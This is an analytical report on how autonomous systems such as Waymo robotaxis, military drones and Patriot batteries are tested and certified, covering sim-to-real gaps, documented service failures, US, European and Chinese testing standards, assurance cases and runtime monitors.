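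That confidence needs checking, because with the paper's values (M = 0.007, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000), Chebyshev's inequality gives a 7 percent chance of error for the robot's first coordinate, while the paper gives 0.28 percent. The inequality also applies to only one state and command at a time, so a guarantee for all of them at once would need a wider margin. The bound is also loose, since it allows a gap of about 11 centimetres in each position coordinate per 0.01-second step, during which the robot can move only one centimetre.

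The approach is still valuable because it shows what a guarantee between test points requires. It gives no bound outside the chosen region, and inside the region the bound depends on L, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from data. An estimate can miss a sudden change between samples, such as when a wheel meets a kerb. The drone's labels change suddenly by nature. If the classifier labels a truck correctly at a haze of 0.50 and wrongly at 0.51, no useful limit on the rate of change exists.

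The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. Covering the TurtleBot's three variables with ε = 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million states, and a fourth variable with a range of four would raise this to nearly a billion. A camera image has thousands of variables. The bound so far connects a simple model to a simulator, and the simulator is assumed to be close to reality. The researchers plan to use real data to measure the gap.

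### Does agreement in tested conditions extend to untested ones?

Agreement between simulated and real results in the tested conditions is, on its own, weak evidence that they will agree in other conditions. In the model-car experiment, all four settings agreed perfectly while the obstacles stood on the straights, so testers who had validated the simulator there would have had good reason to trust it. But when two obstacles were moved to a bend in the same room, the simulator was too pessimistic about the camera network and too optimistic about the other driving system. Correcting the error for the camera network at the bend would have made the simulator worse in the next room, where it was already too optimistic about that network.

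Agreement between simulated and live results extends further beyond the tested conditions when testers know why it should. A car's stopping distance changes smoothly with its speed, so good agreement at 30 and 40 kilometres an hour is strong evidence of agreement at 35, but weaker evidence at 80, where the brakes may overheat. Physics supports this kind of inference for the car and the satellite, but not for the drone's classifier.

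Where such knowledge is missing, testers can check extrapolation directly. They randomly select new conditions from those found in actual use and record the simulator's result for each before running the live test. If the simulator is right in all 59 of 59 new conditions, they can be 95 percent confident that it would be right in at least 95 percent of further conditions selected the same way. Repeated runs in one condition don't add to this count. If the 180 combined runs at Chang'an covered 12 conditions, they would count as 12. At the same confidence level, perfect agreement in 12 randomly selected conditions would still allow disagreement in up to 22 percent of others. Zhang and colleagues chose their conditions from a rating programme rather than at random, so the 22 percent limit doesn't apply to their results.

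This partly answers the question for ordinary use in stable conditions. But it measures only overall agreement, so if the drone fails in 2 percent of conditions, a simulator that is right 95 percent of the time could miss every failure.

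## What deployed systems did that testing had missed

A system in service meets new conditions as often as they naturally occur, and testers find that sample the hardest to obtain. Robotaxis have the best public record of what happens in service. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a very large simulation programme, and US rules require it to report crashes and safety defects. The situations its testing missed can therefore be compared with the four reasons tests miss a situation: an unlisted combination of familiar factors, a factor absent from the model, an opponent's choice, and behaviour that arises among several systems.

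### Waymo's average record

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

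Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and again finds an 82 percent reduction. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, independent researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

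This is strong evidence about the average risk of city driving, and it has no sim-to-real gap. It does not cover freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo also considers its total mileage too small to judge deaths separately, which is consistent with the arithmetic of failure-free miles.

### A flood that the simulator could draw

In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces camera images and laser scans of scenes its cars have never encountered. Engineers can request a scene in ordinary language. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo says that simulating such events prepares its software for rare situations long before its cars encounter them on the road. Chinese researchers make much the same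 claim about simulating situations that never happened.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

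The simulator could generate flood water and the car's sensors detected it, so the failure did not involve an unknown object. The published scene shows a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, and the failure may have required both deep water and a faster road. Or Waymo may have simulated that combination and counted slowing down as a pass. The cause field in the recall report is blank. In either case, an engineer who can simulate a flood still has to run the right version of it and decide correctly what the car should do.

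As a first remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. Like the drone's patrol boundary, such a limit holds whatever the learned software does.

### Stopped school buses

School buses with flashing red lights are common on American roads, and the law clearly requires drivers to stop and wait for them. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses after stopping, while the stop arm was still out.

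Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Earlier versions had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The combination could cause a car waiting correctly for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off.

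This was an unlisted combination, but the new factor was in the software, not on the road. An adaptive search tuned to the previous release would not have concentrated on school buses, because that release did not fail this way. Rerunning a library of school-bus scenarios on every new version is a better defence, as long as the simulated buses move realistically enough to trigger the fault.

The failure was rare per mile. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its fleet was driving about two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a million-mile road trial would have had a 43 percent chance of producing none. But the failure rate per school bus must have been far higher. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, for example, it would have failed at about one bus in 60,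 and 200 staged encounters would have had a 97 percent chance of exposing the fault. In this case, testing from a written scenario list, with enough repetitions, could have done better than random driving.

Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. In a letter that NHTSA has published, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the new software, but that can't explain the later cases. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School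 Buses*.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

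The car had behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A simulation without remote assistants leaves out that kind of mistake. Another car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the investigators added that case to their inquiry, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final findings 12 to 24 months after the start of the investigation.

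Service data at least allow a quick check on repairs to a frequent failure. The district was recording an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the chance of two school weeks without a violation would have been only 5 percent, so Waymo and the district could learn within a month whether a correction had made a large difference.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents test an important assumption behind parallel testing, that engineers who see one surprise can protect the system against others like it.

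Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It stopped freeway driving again and changed the software to correct both faults and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this history.

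Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

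California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all five areas where it had used them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it filed two recalls, one over how its cars responded to closed lanes and one over how they responded to hand signals (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already corrected the response to police hand signals. It had no final software remedy for closed lanes by 30 November, and kept its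 cars off freeways instead.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but they weaken the case for correcting a model after each surprise. Closed lanes are common, simulators can represent cones, and Waymo had 13 recorded entries from spring to learn from, with the engineers and computing power to do so. The June repair may have prevented many further entries, but it did not cover every situation of this kind. The spring cases look like unlisted combinations, such as cones together with another hazard that the software ranked higher. A police officer who deliberately slows every lane is more likely to be missing from a traffic model, although it isn't publicly known whether Waymo had simulated one.

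The 13 spring entries fell on only three days. Cars with identical software that reach the same closure on the same night will tend to make the same mistake, so their miles are not independent trials. A fleet can drive millions of miles without a failure and then have seven in a day. Ten patrol drones with the same classifier would have the same weakness, since one unusual truck could fool every drone that flew over it.

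### San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that stopped mid-ride in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had designed its software to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

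Those earlier successes were poor evidence about a large outage, because the queue grows only when questions arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. If the assistants can handle 40 questions a minute, an outage that produces 30 questions a minute causes only short waits. At 50 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last one waits seven and a half minutes for an answer.

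Some of the stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. This is emergent behaviour, because Waymo had designed for the situation at each junction and the failure arose from the fleet and its assistants together. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

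### Three military cases

Armed forces publish much less about how their automated systems behave, and the few documented cases cannot support an estimate of any failure rate.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers, so a system can surprise its users without having a learned component. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising missiles that home on radar were very broad, and that the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. None of these conditions would have caused the shootdown alone, so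 the case is an unlisted combination of conditions, in which failure among connected systems also played a large part.

Testing had already found part of the problem, but nobody had fixed it. A US Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. The task force also found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But with about 60 Patriot units in the theatre and 41,000 allied sorties, they had many millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to deaths.

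The other two cases come from trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month, and that another had then hit its side and gone over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters' sources blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own controls and another supplier's autonomy software. The controls and the autonomy software might well have passed if each had been tested alone.

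Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a third case in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The Marines chose these methods to defeat the detector, like the enemy who spreads a patterned tarpaulin over a convoy. The exercise was also a good test, because one day with motivated people exposed a weakness that more footage of walking Marines would not have revealed.

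| Surprise | Best explanation among the four | How sure is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Unlisted combination: deep water on a faster road | Uncertain; a wrong pass criterion is also possible |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Unlisted combination of two software functions | Well supported by Waymo's analysis |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Missing factor: a remote assistant's error | The error is documented, but the investigation continues |
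| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Unlisted combinations | Plausible for spring, unclear for autumn |
| San Francisco power cut | Behaviour among several systems | Well supported |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Unlisted combination, with failures among systems | Well supported, though exercises had shown part of it |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Behaviour among several systems | Based on press reports |
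| Marines and the detector | An opponent's choice | Clear |

Familiar things caused nearly all of these failures, which favours adaptive testing because it is good at searching combinations. But the list is biased towards common situations, because they produce repeated failures, which lead to recalls. A single failure caused by something as odd as the farm trailer might never attract an investigator's attention, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence of whether the risk has a heavy tail.

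### What incident records leave out

Waymo's average crash rate can be good even if its vehicles fail in ways that testing missed. The school-bus passes and the autumn freeway incursions involved no collisions, so they didn't add to the rate. The San Francisco jam added to it only if a car hit something. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but it also leaves out any crash in which a robotaxi causes two other cars to collide.

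Near misses are discovered largely by luck. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, but many districts have no such cameras, so Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are a small part of the total. When NHTSA opened its own investigation in October 2025, it also judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely, given how far the fleet drove each week.

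A long record can also make a bad release hard to detect, because Waymo combines all its software versions to get enough miles for a reliable comparison. The version with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, less than 7 percent of the total. If that version had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction in those crashes would have fallen only from 82 to about 81 percent.

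For judging simulation itself, the most serious omission is the failures that it caught. The share of faults found before release is

share caught = C / (C + M)

where C is the number caught and M the number missed. Recalls reveal some of M. If Waymo's simulations had exposed 995 serious faults and missed five, they would have caught 99.5 percent. If they had exposed five and missed five, they would have caught half. The public record would look the same in both cases. An authority could ask a developer for C, along with the date and software version of each discovery, and for the results of any simulations of a situation that later caused an incident.

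Even a complete record from peacetime roads would be little help in predicting how vehicles would perform against an enemy. The road crews, police officers and bus drivers in Waymo's record were not trying to make its cars fail, but an enemy could copy any arrangement of cones that had led vehicles into a closed lane.

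## What military and civil authorities accept as proof

American, European and Chinese authorities do not require proof that a learning system will behave well in every situation, and they differ in what they accept instead. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook warns that black-box components, whose reasoning testers cannot inspect, "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". The guidebook is only advisory, but it describes most of the methods that an American programme would offer as evidence.

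### Black boxes, learning and coverage

Reading the code of a trained component reveals little, because the patterns it relies on come from its training data. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that may stop for any object of a certain shade of red. It could pass every test with real stop signs and still brake for a red barn. Testers can look for such faults by feeding the component misleading inputs. They can also use "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the system perceived and how it chose its action. If the patrol drone followed a civilian truck, the record would show whether the classifier had mislabelled the truck or the planner had ignored a correct label. The department concedes that such a record may still not explain an AI component's choices.

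Test results for a component that keeps learning in service describe it only as it was when tested. In the department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, so testers have to find out whether it now also avoids brown ground that it could cross. Routine experience can also erase what a system learned about rare but important situations. After months of seeing tractors, the patrol drone might no longer recognise an armoured vehicle, but its record would still look perfect because armoured vehicles hardly ever appear on its patrols. Testers would notice only if they regularly reran a fixed set of rare cases, and these tests would detect the loss after it happened without predicting what the drone will forget next.

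The department separates the realism of each test from coverage, the number of different conditions tested. Repeating one condition measures only how much the results vary. The department estimates that there are billions or trillions of possible combinations of conditions. It also warns against confusing coverage of conditions with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test has run. The warning matters especially for a neural network, which runs almost the same lines for every image, so one photograph of a truck could bring the code coverage of the drone's classifier close to 100 percent.

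### Simulation as evidence

The Department of Defense says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it. It prefers government-owned simulators because a developer has an interest in the result. Where practical, it wants the simulation to run the exact software that the real system uses. It also asks testers to keep comparing the simulator with physical tests.

Some claims in the guidebook go further than this caution allows. One is that simulation addresses all operational conditions and edge cases, although the same chapter warns that simulators may not represent the complexity of the real world. Another is that continuous testing keeps an opaque component's behaviour predictable and safe. An authority should give more weight to the warnings, because the guidebook offers no method for achieving either result.

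Using the real software can also make simulation slow. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulated world makes the test less realistic. If the patrol drone's software had this limitation, 100,000 one-hour patrols would take more than 11 years on one computer, or about six weeks on 100.

The department's closest equivalent to adaptive testing is automated outlier and boundary search. A program looks for conditions in which the system's output changes rapidly, such as the haze level at which the drone's label for a truck changes, and testers then fly the real drone in those conditions. This is sensible because simulation is used to select the tests, while the results come from real flights. The department lists the method's need for a representative model as a limitation.

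Live-virtual-constructive testing follows a similar progression. Testers begin mostly with computer-controlled forces and add human operators and real equipment as the system matures.

The department also describes experimentation as a process of discovery that is "not about certification", with success criteria that may change during the experiment. Much of what Chinese researchers propose for parallel testing would fit this description. Flexible criteria help engineers learn, but they would invalidate a statistical demonstration. Testers cannot support a claim of 95 percent confidence if they can decide after a flight whether following a farm trailer counts as a failure.

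Operational testing of the F-35 fighter relied partly on a simulator that needed official acceptance. American test ranges could not assemble enough modern air defences and enemy aircraft for the fighter's hardest missions, so the Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Operational testing began in December 2018, but pilots did not complete the 64 required simulated missions until September 2023, largely because building and validating the simulator took years longer than planned. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

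Accreditation of this kind requires an inference, because engineers can compare the simulator with real flights only in simpler missions. The missions that justified building it have no live counterpart. As with the satellite, known physics supports the inference, and human pilots supplied the judgement in the cockpit. The 64 missions were also a modest number for estimating rare failures. Even if all had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below a bound of just under 5 percent.

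### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The patrol drone only follows vehicles and reports their positions, so it falls outside the definition unless it or the second drone can attack. The Department of Defense still recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems.

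Senior officials review such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which implies that some risk will remain. Its test rules require "sufficient confidence" but give no number.

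Testers' duties continue after the initial operational test. They must check that changes have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new operating states and, if the operational test office directs it, test each one. A change to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

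These triggers suit conventional software better than a retrained classifier. Retraining may leave the drone with the same two states, patrolling and following, and the same written rule that it follows any vehicle with a military score above 0.60. But different vehicles now score above 0.60. An authority that looked only for new states or rules would miss this change, so it would have to rely on the separate check of safety features and make sure that check covers the classifier's errors.

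The directive also requires the armed service that owns the weapon to monitor whether changes in its surroundings call for more tests. The Pentagon's independent operational test office has the power to order those tests, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The written standard of evidence stayed the same, but the cut left fewer independent people to judge whether a programme had met it.

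### Arguments in place of exhaustive tests

Well before the guidebook, researchers who advise the Pentagon doubted that testing alone could be enough. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the US government, gave two reasons why statistical sampling would fail. An autonomous system has too many possible states for testers to try even a representative sample, and nobody knows how often each state will occur, even when no enemy is involved.

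The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many sightings testers collect, not on how many different sightings are possible. A run of 2,995 sightings without an error supports the same bound on the error rate whether the camera can produce a thousand different images or 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰. The second reason is much stronger, especially for wartime use.

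Sparrow and colleagues accept that ordinary tests still work for some automated functions, such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a simple threshold on a sensor that engineers understand. For complex systems, they want instruments that show whether an error arose in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. They also want developers to combine all the available evidence in an "assurance argument".

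Explosives have been cited as a precedent for accepting analysis where trials cannot provide proof. Armed forces accept weapons containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough trials to confirm such figures. The precedent applies poorly to a drone's classifier, because engineers can analyse the physical barriers that stop a charge from detonating but have no comparable explanation of why a classifier labels a trailer as a rocket launcher.

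A National Academies committee that studied the US Air Force's testing of AI in 2023 also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, and gave particular attention to deliberate attacks on trained models.

The Department of Defense now recommends the same kind of argument under the name "assurance case". The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the drone, the main claim might be that it will rarely send the second drone after a civilian vehicle on one particular road in daylight. It would depend on three smaller claims:

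- The classifier's error rate is low on the types of vehicle in the test record.
- Vehicles of unfamiliar types are rare on that road.
- The second drone cannot follow anything beyond the patrol area.

Real flights could support the first two claims, and engineers could verify the third by analysing the software that enforces the boundary. The department also asks developers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Snow on the lens would be a defeater for the first claim.

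An assurance case makes it easier to see which claims rest on simulation and which on flights, but it can include only the defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that somebody has thought of. Doubts also accumulate across claims. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of three claims, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 percent, and for ten claims it could be as low as 50 percent. The department acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to calculate.

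### Road and aviation rules

Civil regulators also rely on several kinds of evidence. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations developed a "multi-pillar" method for automated driving. It combines a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles follow a similar approach and require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible.

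The pillars offset some of each other's weaknesses. Simulation can cover many combinations, a track test checks a few of them with a real car, and public roads add situations missing from the catalogue. The audit examines how the manufacturer searches for hazards, which matters because a regulator cannot repeat the whole search. But a short road test will rarely include unusual hazards, so most of them will be found through monitoring after approval. The regulator therefore accepts that some hazards will be discovered in traffic, and relies on the manufacturer to report them and respond.

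The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists human crews or works with them. An applicant defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the component is supposed to work, and shows that its data cover that domain completely and representatively. The guidance applies only to components that finish learning before approval, which avoids the hardest problem of approving a component that continues to change in service.

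For the patrol drone, the domain might specify height, haze, sun angle and road type. A monitor could measure those conditions and warn the operator when the drone leaves the domain. But the drone could encounter the farm trailer while flying at a permitted height, over a permitted road and in clear light, and a monitor that measured only those conditions would raise no alarm.

### Chinese standards for testing

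The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional association, published three relevant standards in autumn 2025. Association standards are voluntary in China, and these are not the PLA's own acceptance rules. But research centres of the state weapons and shipbuilding industries helped draft two of them, so they are good evidence of what Chinese specialists consider sound practice.

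CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) covers drones, ground vehicles and boats that work together. Testing moves from simulation to hardware-in-the-loop to physical trials, and a system must pass a review before each move. The standard provides for groups of two to eight machines, nine to 20, and more than 20. Testers subject the groups to communication delays of 50 milliseconds to two seconds, loss of satellite navigation and the failure of individual machines. In the physical trials, the machines carry out contested tasks, such as surrounding a moving target or working under electronic jamming.

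CICC also requires the final report to compare each measure across the three stages. This rule is valuable because it would show an authority directly how far simulated results differ from real ones.

CICC goes too far, though, when it says that verification in this three-stage loop can ensure reliability from design to practical use. The conditions come from a preset list, and testers have to cover only three combinations of weather and light: sun by day, rain at dusk and fog at night. If the patrol drone failed in the third, nobody could tell whether fog or darkness caused the failure. Six of the nine possible combinations would remain untested, including fog by day and rain at night. The standard also sets no minimum number of runs and no pass mark for recognising targets. Its table for recording recognition describes the number of correctly identified targets as the total number present,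 apparently because of a copying error.

CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) deals with how easily and thoroughly testers can examine a system. Three of its measures compare what they did with a list:

| Measure | What testers count | What they divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Key-scenario coverage | Key scenarios tested | Key scenarios in the plan |
| Fault-injection coverage | Fault types introduced on purpose | Known fault types |
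| Attack coverage | Attack strategies carried out | Attack strategies in the plan |

A developer can reach 100 percent on all three scores with a short list, and discovering a new fault type lowers the second score until testers have introduced that fault too. Testers then combine nine qualities, including coverage and reproducibility, into a grade from A to E, using a weighted average with weights chosen by experts. If all nine had equal weight, a system that scored zero on coverage and perfectly on the other eight would get 8/9, or 0.89. That earns a B, which CICC describes as covering the great majority of scenarios and fault types. An authority should therefore check each score separately, along with the list behind it.

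The third standard comes closest to dealing with the unexpected. CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) defines reliability as keeping performance acceptable when data change, opponents interfere or parts fail. It requires tests with extreme conditions and combinations of disturbances. But the definition applies only to a specified environment and period, and under the standard, a model need only generalise to data like those it learned from.

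Two of its formulas also need care. The first divides failures by the number of times the system had to act, so even a short run without failures gives a failure rate of zero, with no allowance for chance. The second divides the range of operating conditions into boxes and counts how many contain data. With ten factors and ten intervals for each, there are ten billion boxes, and a million data points can fill at most 0.01 percent of them. A high score is possible only with few factors or wide intervals, and the score does not account for factors that were left out.

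The more useful requirements apply after release. CICC requires systems to report their uncertainty and developers to decide in advance what happens when confidence is low, for example by passing the case to a person. Developers must also watch for declining performance and keep at least one stable earlier version to return to. These measures would help with a truck in thick haze if the classifier gave it a low confidence score, but not with a trailer that it confidently labelled as a rocket launcher.

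None of the three standards gives an authority grounds to certify behaviour beyond the conditions its testers specify. The standards give Chinese developers a common procedure and vocabulary, which the field lacked when Liang and colleagues reviewed swarm testing in 2020.

### China's objection to weapons that evolve

Chinese diplomats have been stricter about weapons that learn than the researchers who design tests for such weapons. At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, China listed five characteristics of the weapons that should concern negotiators. The last was evolution, meaning that a device could learn on its own from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond human expectations. In 2022, China used a similar list to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

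One of the five characteristics on the list is that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that keeps learning but has a working off switch would not be ruled out. China has also not endorsed the American-led political declaration on military AI, which 58 countries support by the Department of Defense's count. The declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for checks that self-learning systems have kept their critical safety features.

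The diplomatic position and the research can still be compatible, but only if developers freeze learning before release or design the system to limit what learning can change.

### Certifying a bounded use

American, British and European approaches are converging on a more modest form of approval, in which the authority certifies a narrow use, monitors the system in operation, and widens the permitted use as evidence grows. The Department of Defense calls its version task-based certification and compares it with the way human operators qualify for one task after another. It would withhold approval for any task on which the system has not yet been shown to be trustworthy.

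The authority might first permit the patrol drone to follow vehicles on one road in clear daylight. In haze, the drone would still fly and record its labels, but a person would decide whether it should follow a vehicle. Once those records were good enough, the authority could extend the permit to haze.

Separate limits for each condition are statistically stronger than a limit on the average because they hold for any mix of those conditions. If the drone's error rate is below one in 1,000 in clear light and also in haze, neither a hazy season nor an enemy who chooses to move in haze can push the overall rate above that limit. The guarantee does not cover new objects, so an enemy could still introduce a decoy that makes the classifier worse within each condition.

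This requires more testing. If a tenth of all sightings occur in haze, the drones must make about 30,000 sightings to collect 2,995 hazy ones. Even a fleet of ten would need 75 days for that, far longer than the three weeks between retrainings. Five factors with two values each produce 32 conditions, which would require almost 96,000 error-free sightings if results from one condition could not be used as evidence for another. Engineers can reduce this number by showing why results should carry over, but that again requires an argument.

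Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, describe a similar progression for drones that fly with piloted jets. They work for QinetiQ, a British company that runs test ranges for the UK Ministry of Defence and so has a commercial interest in such programmes. Testers first simulate everything, then feed data from real aircraft to the drone's software on the ground. Next, the drone flies for real while the piloted jets are simulated. The drone and jets then fly in separate airspace, and the results help to validate a digital twin. Finally, testers reduce the separation step by step.

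Each stage in this sequence exposes people to a risk only after a safer stage has provided some evidence about it. Moving to the next stage still requires judgement, because a drone that behaves well a mile from a simulated jet has not yet been exposed to the turbulence or radio interference of a real one.

European armed forces do not yet use the approach routinely. In August 2026, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, proposed demonstrating incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. In their paper, *Software-Defined Defence*, they argue that many simulation and assurance methods are proven in civilian industries but still need to be validated against adversaries and under military certification rules.

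Runtime assurance is meant to enforce the limits while the system operates, using a monitor that the Department of Defense describes as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software. It also lets testers try risky manoeuvres, because they know the wrapper will intervene.

The department lists several drawbacks. The wrapper uses computing power, makes the system more complex and needs its own verification. The boundary is also hard to define when safety depends on many variables at once. A boundary that depends on satellite navigation fails if an enemy jams the signal, unless the drone has another way to find its position. Finally, there has to be a safe response. Turning back is safe for a drone on patrol, but may not be for one guiding a convoy through a minefield.

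A monitor's most serious weakness is that it can miss a bad decision made within the limits. If the classifier labels a civilian truck as military, the drone may follow it at a legal height and speed without leaving the patrol area. The monitor would not raise an alarm because the drone would have broken no limit. If ten drones each pass 40 civilian vehicles a day and the classifier mislabels one in 1,000, this mistake happens about every two and a half days.

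Authorities can reduce the harm by limiting what a label can trigger, for example by requiring a person to confirm it before the second drone leaves its route. If that person caught nine errors in ten, the interval between wrongful pursuits would grow to 25 days. But a person who sees only the blurred image that the classifier mislabelled may well make the same mistake, so testers would have to measure how many errors people catch.

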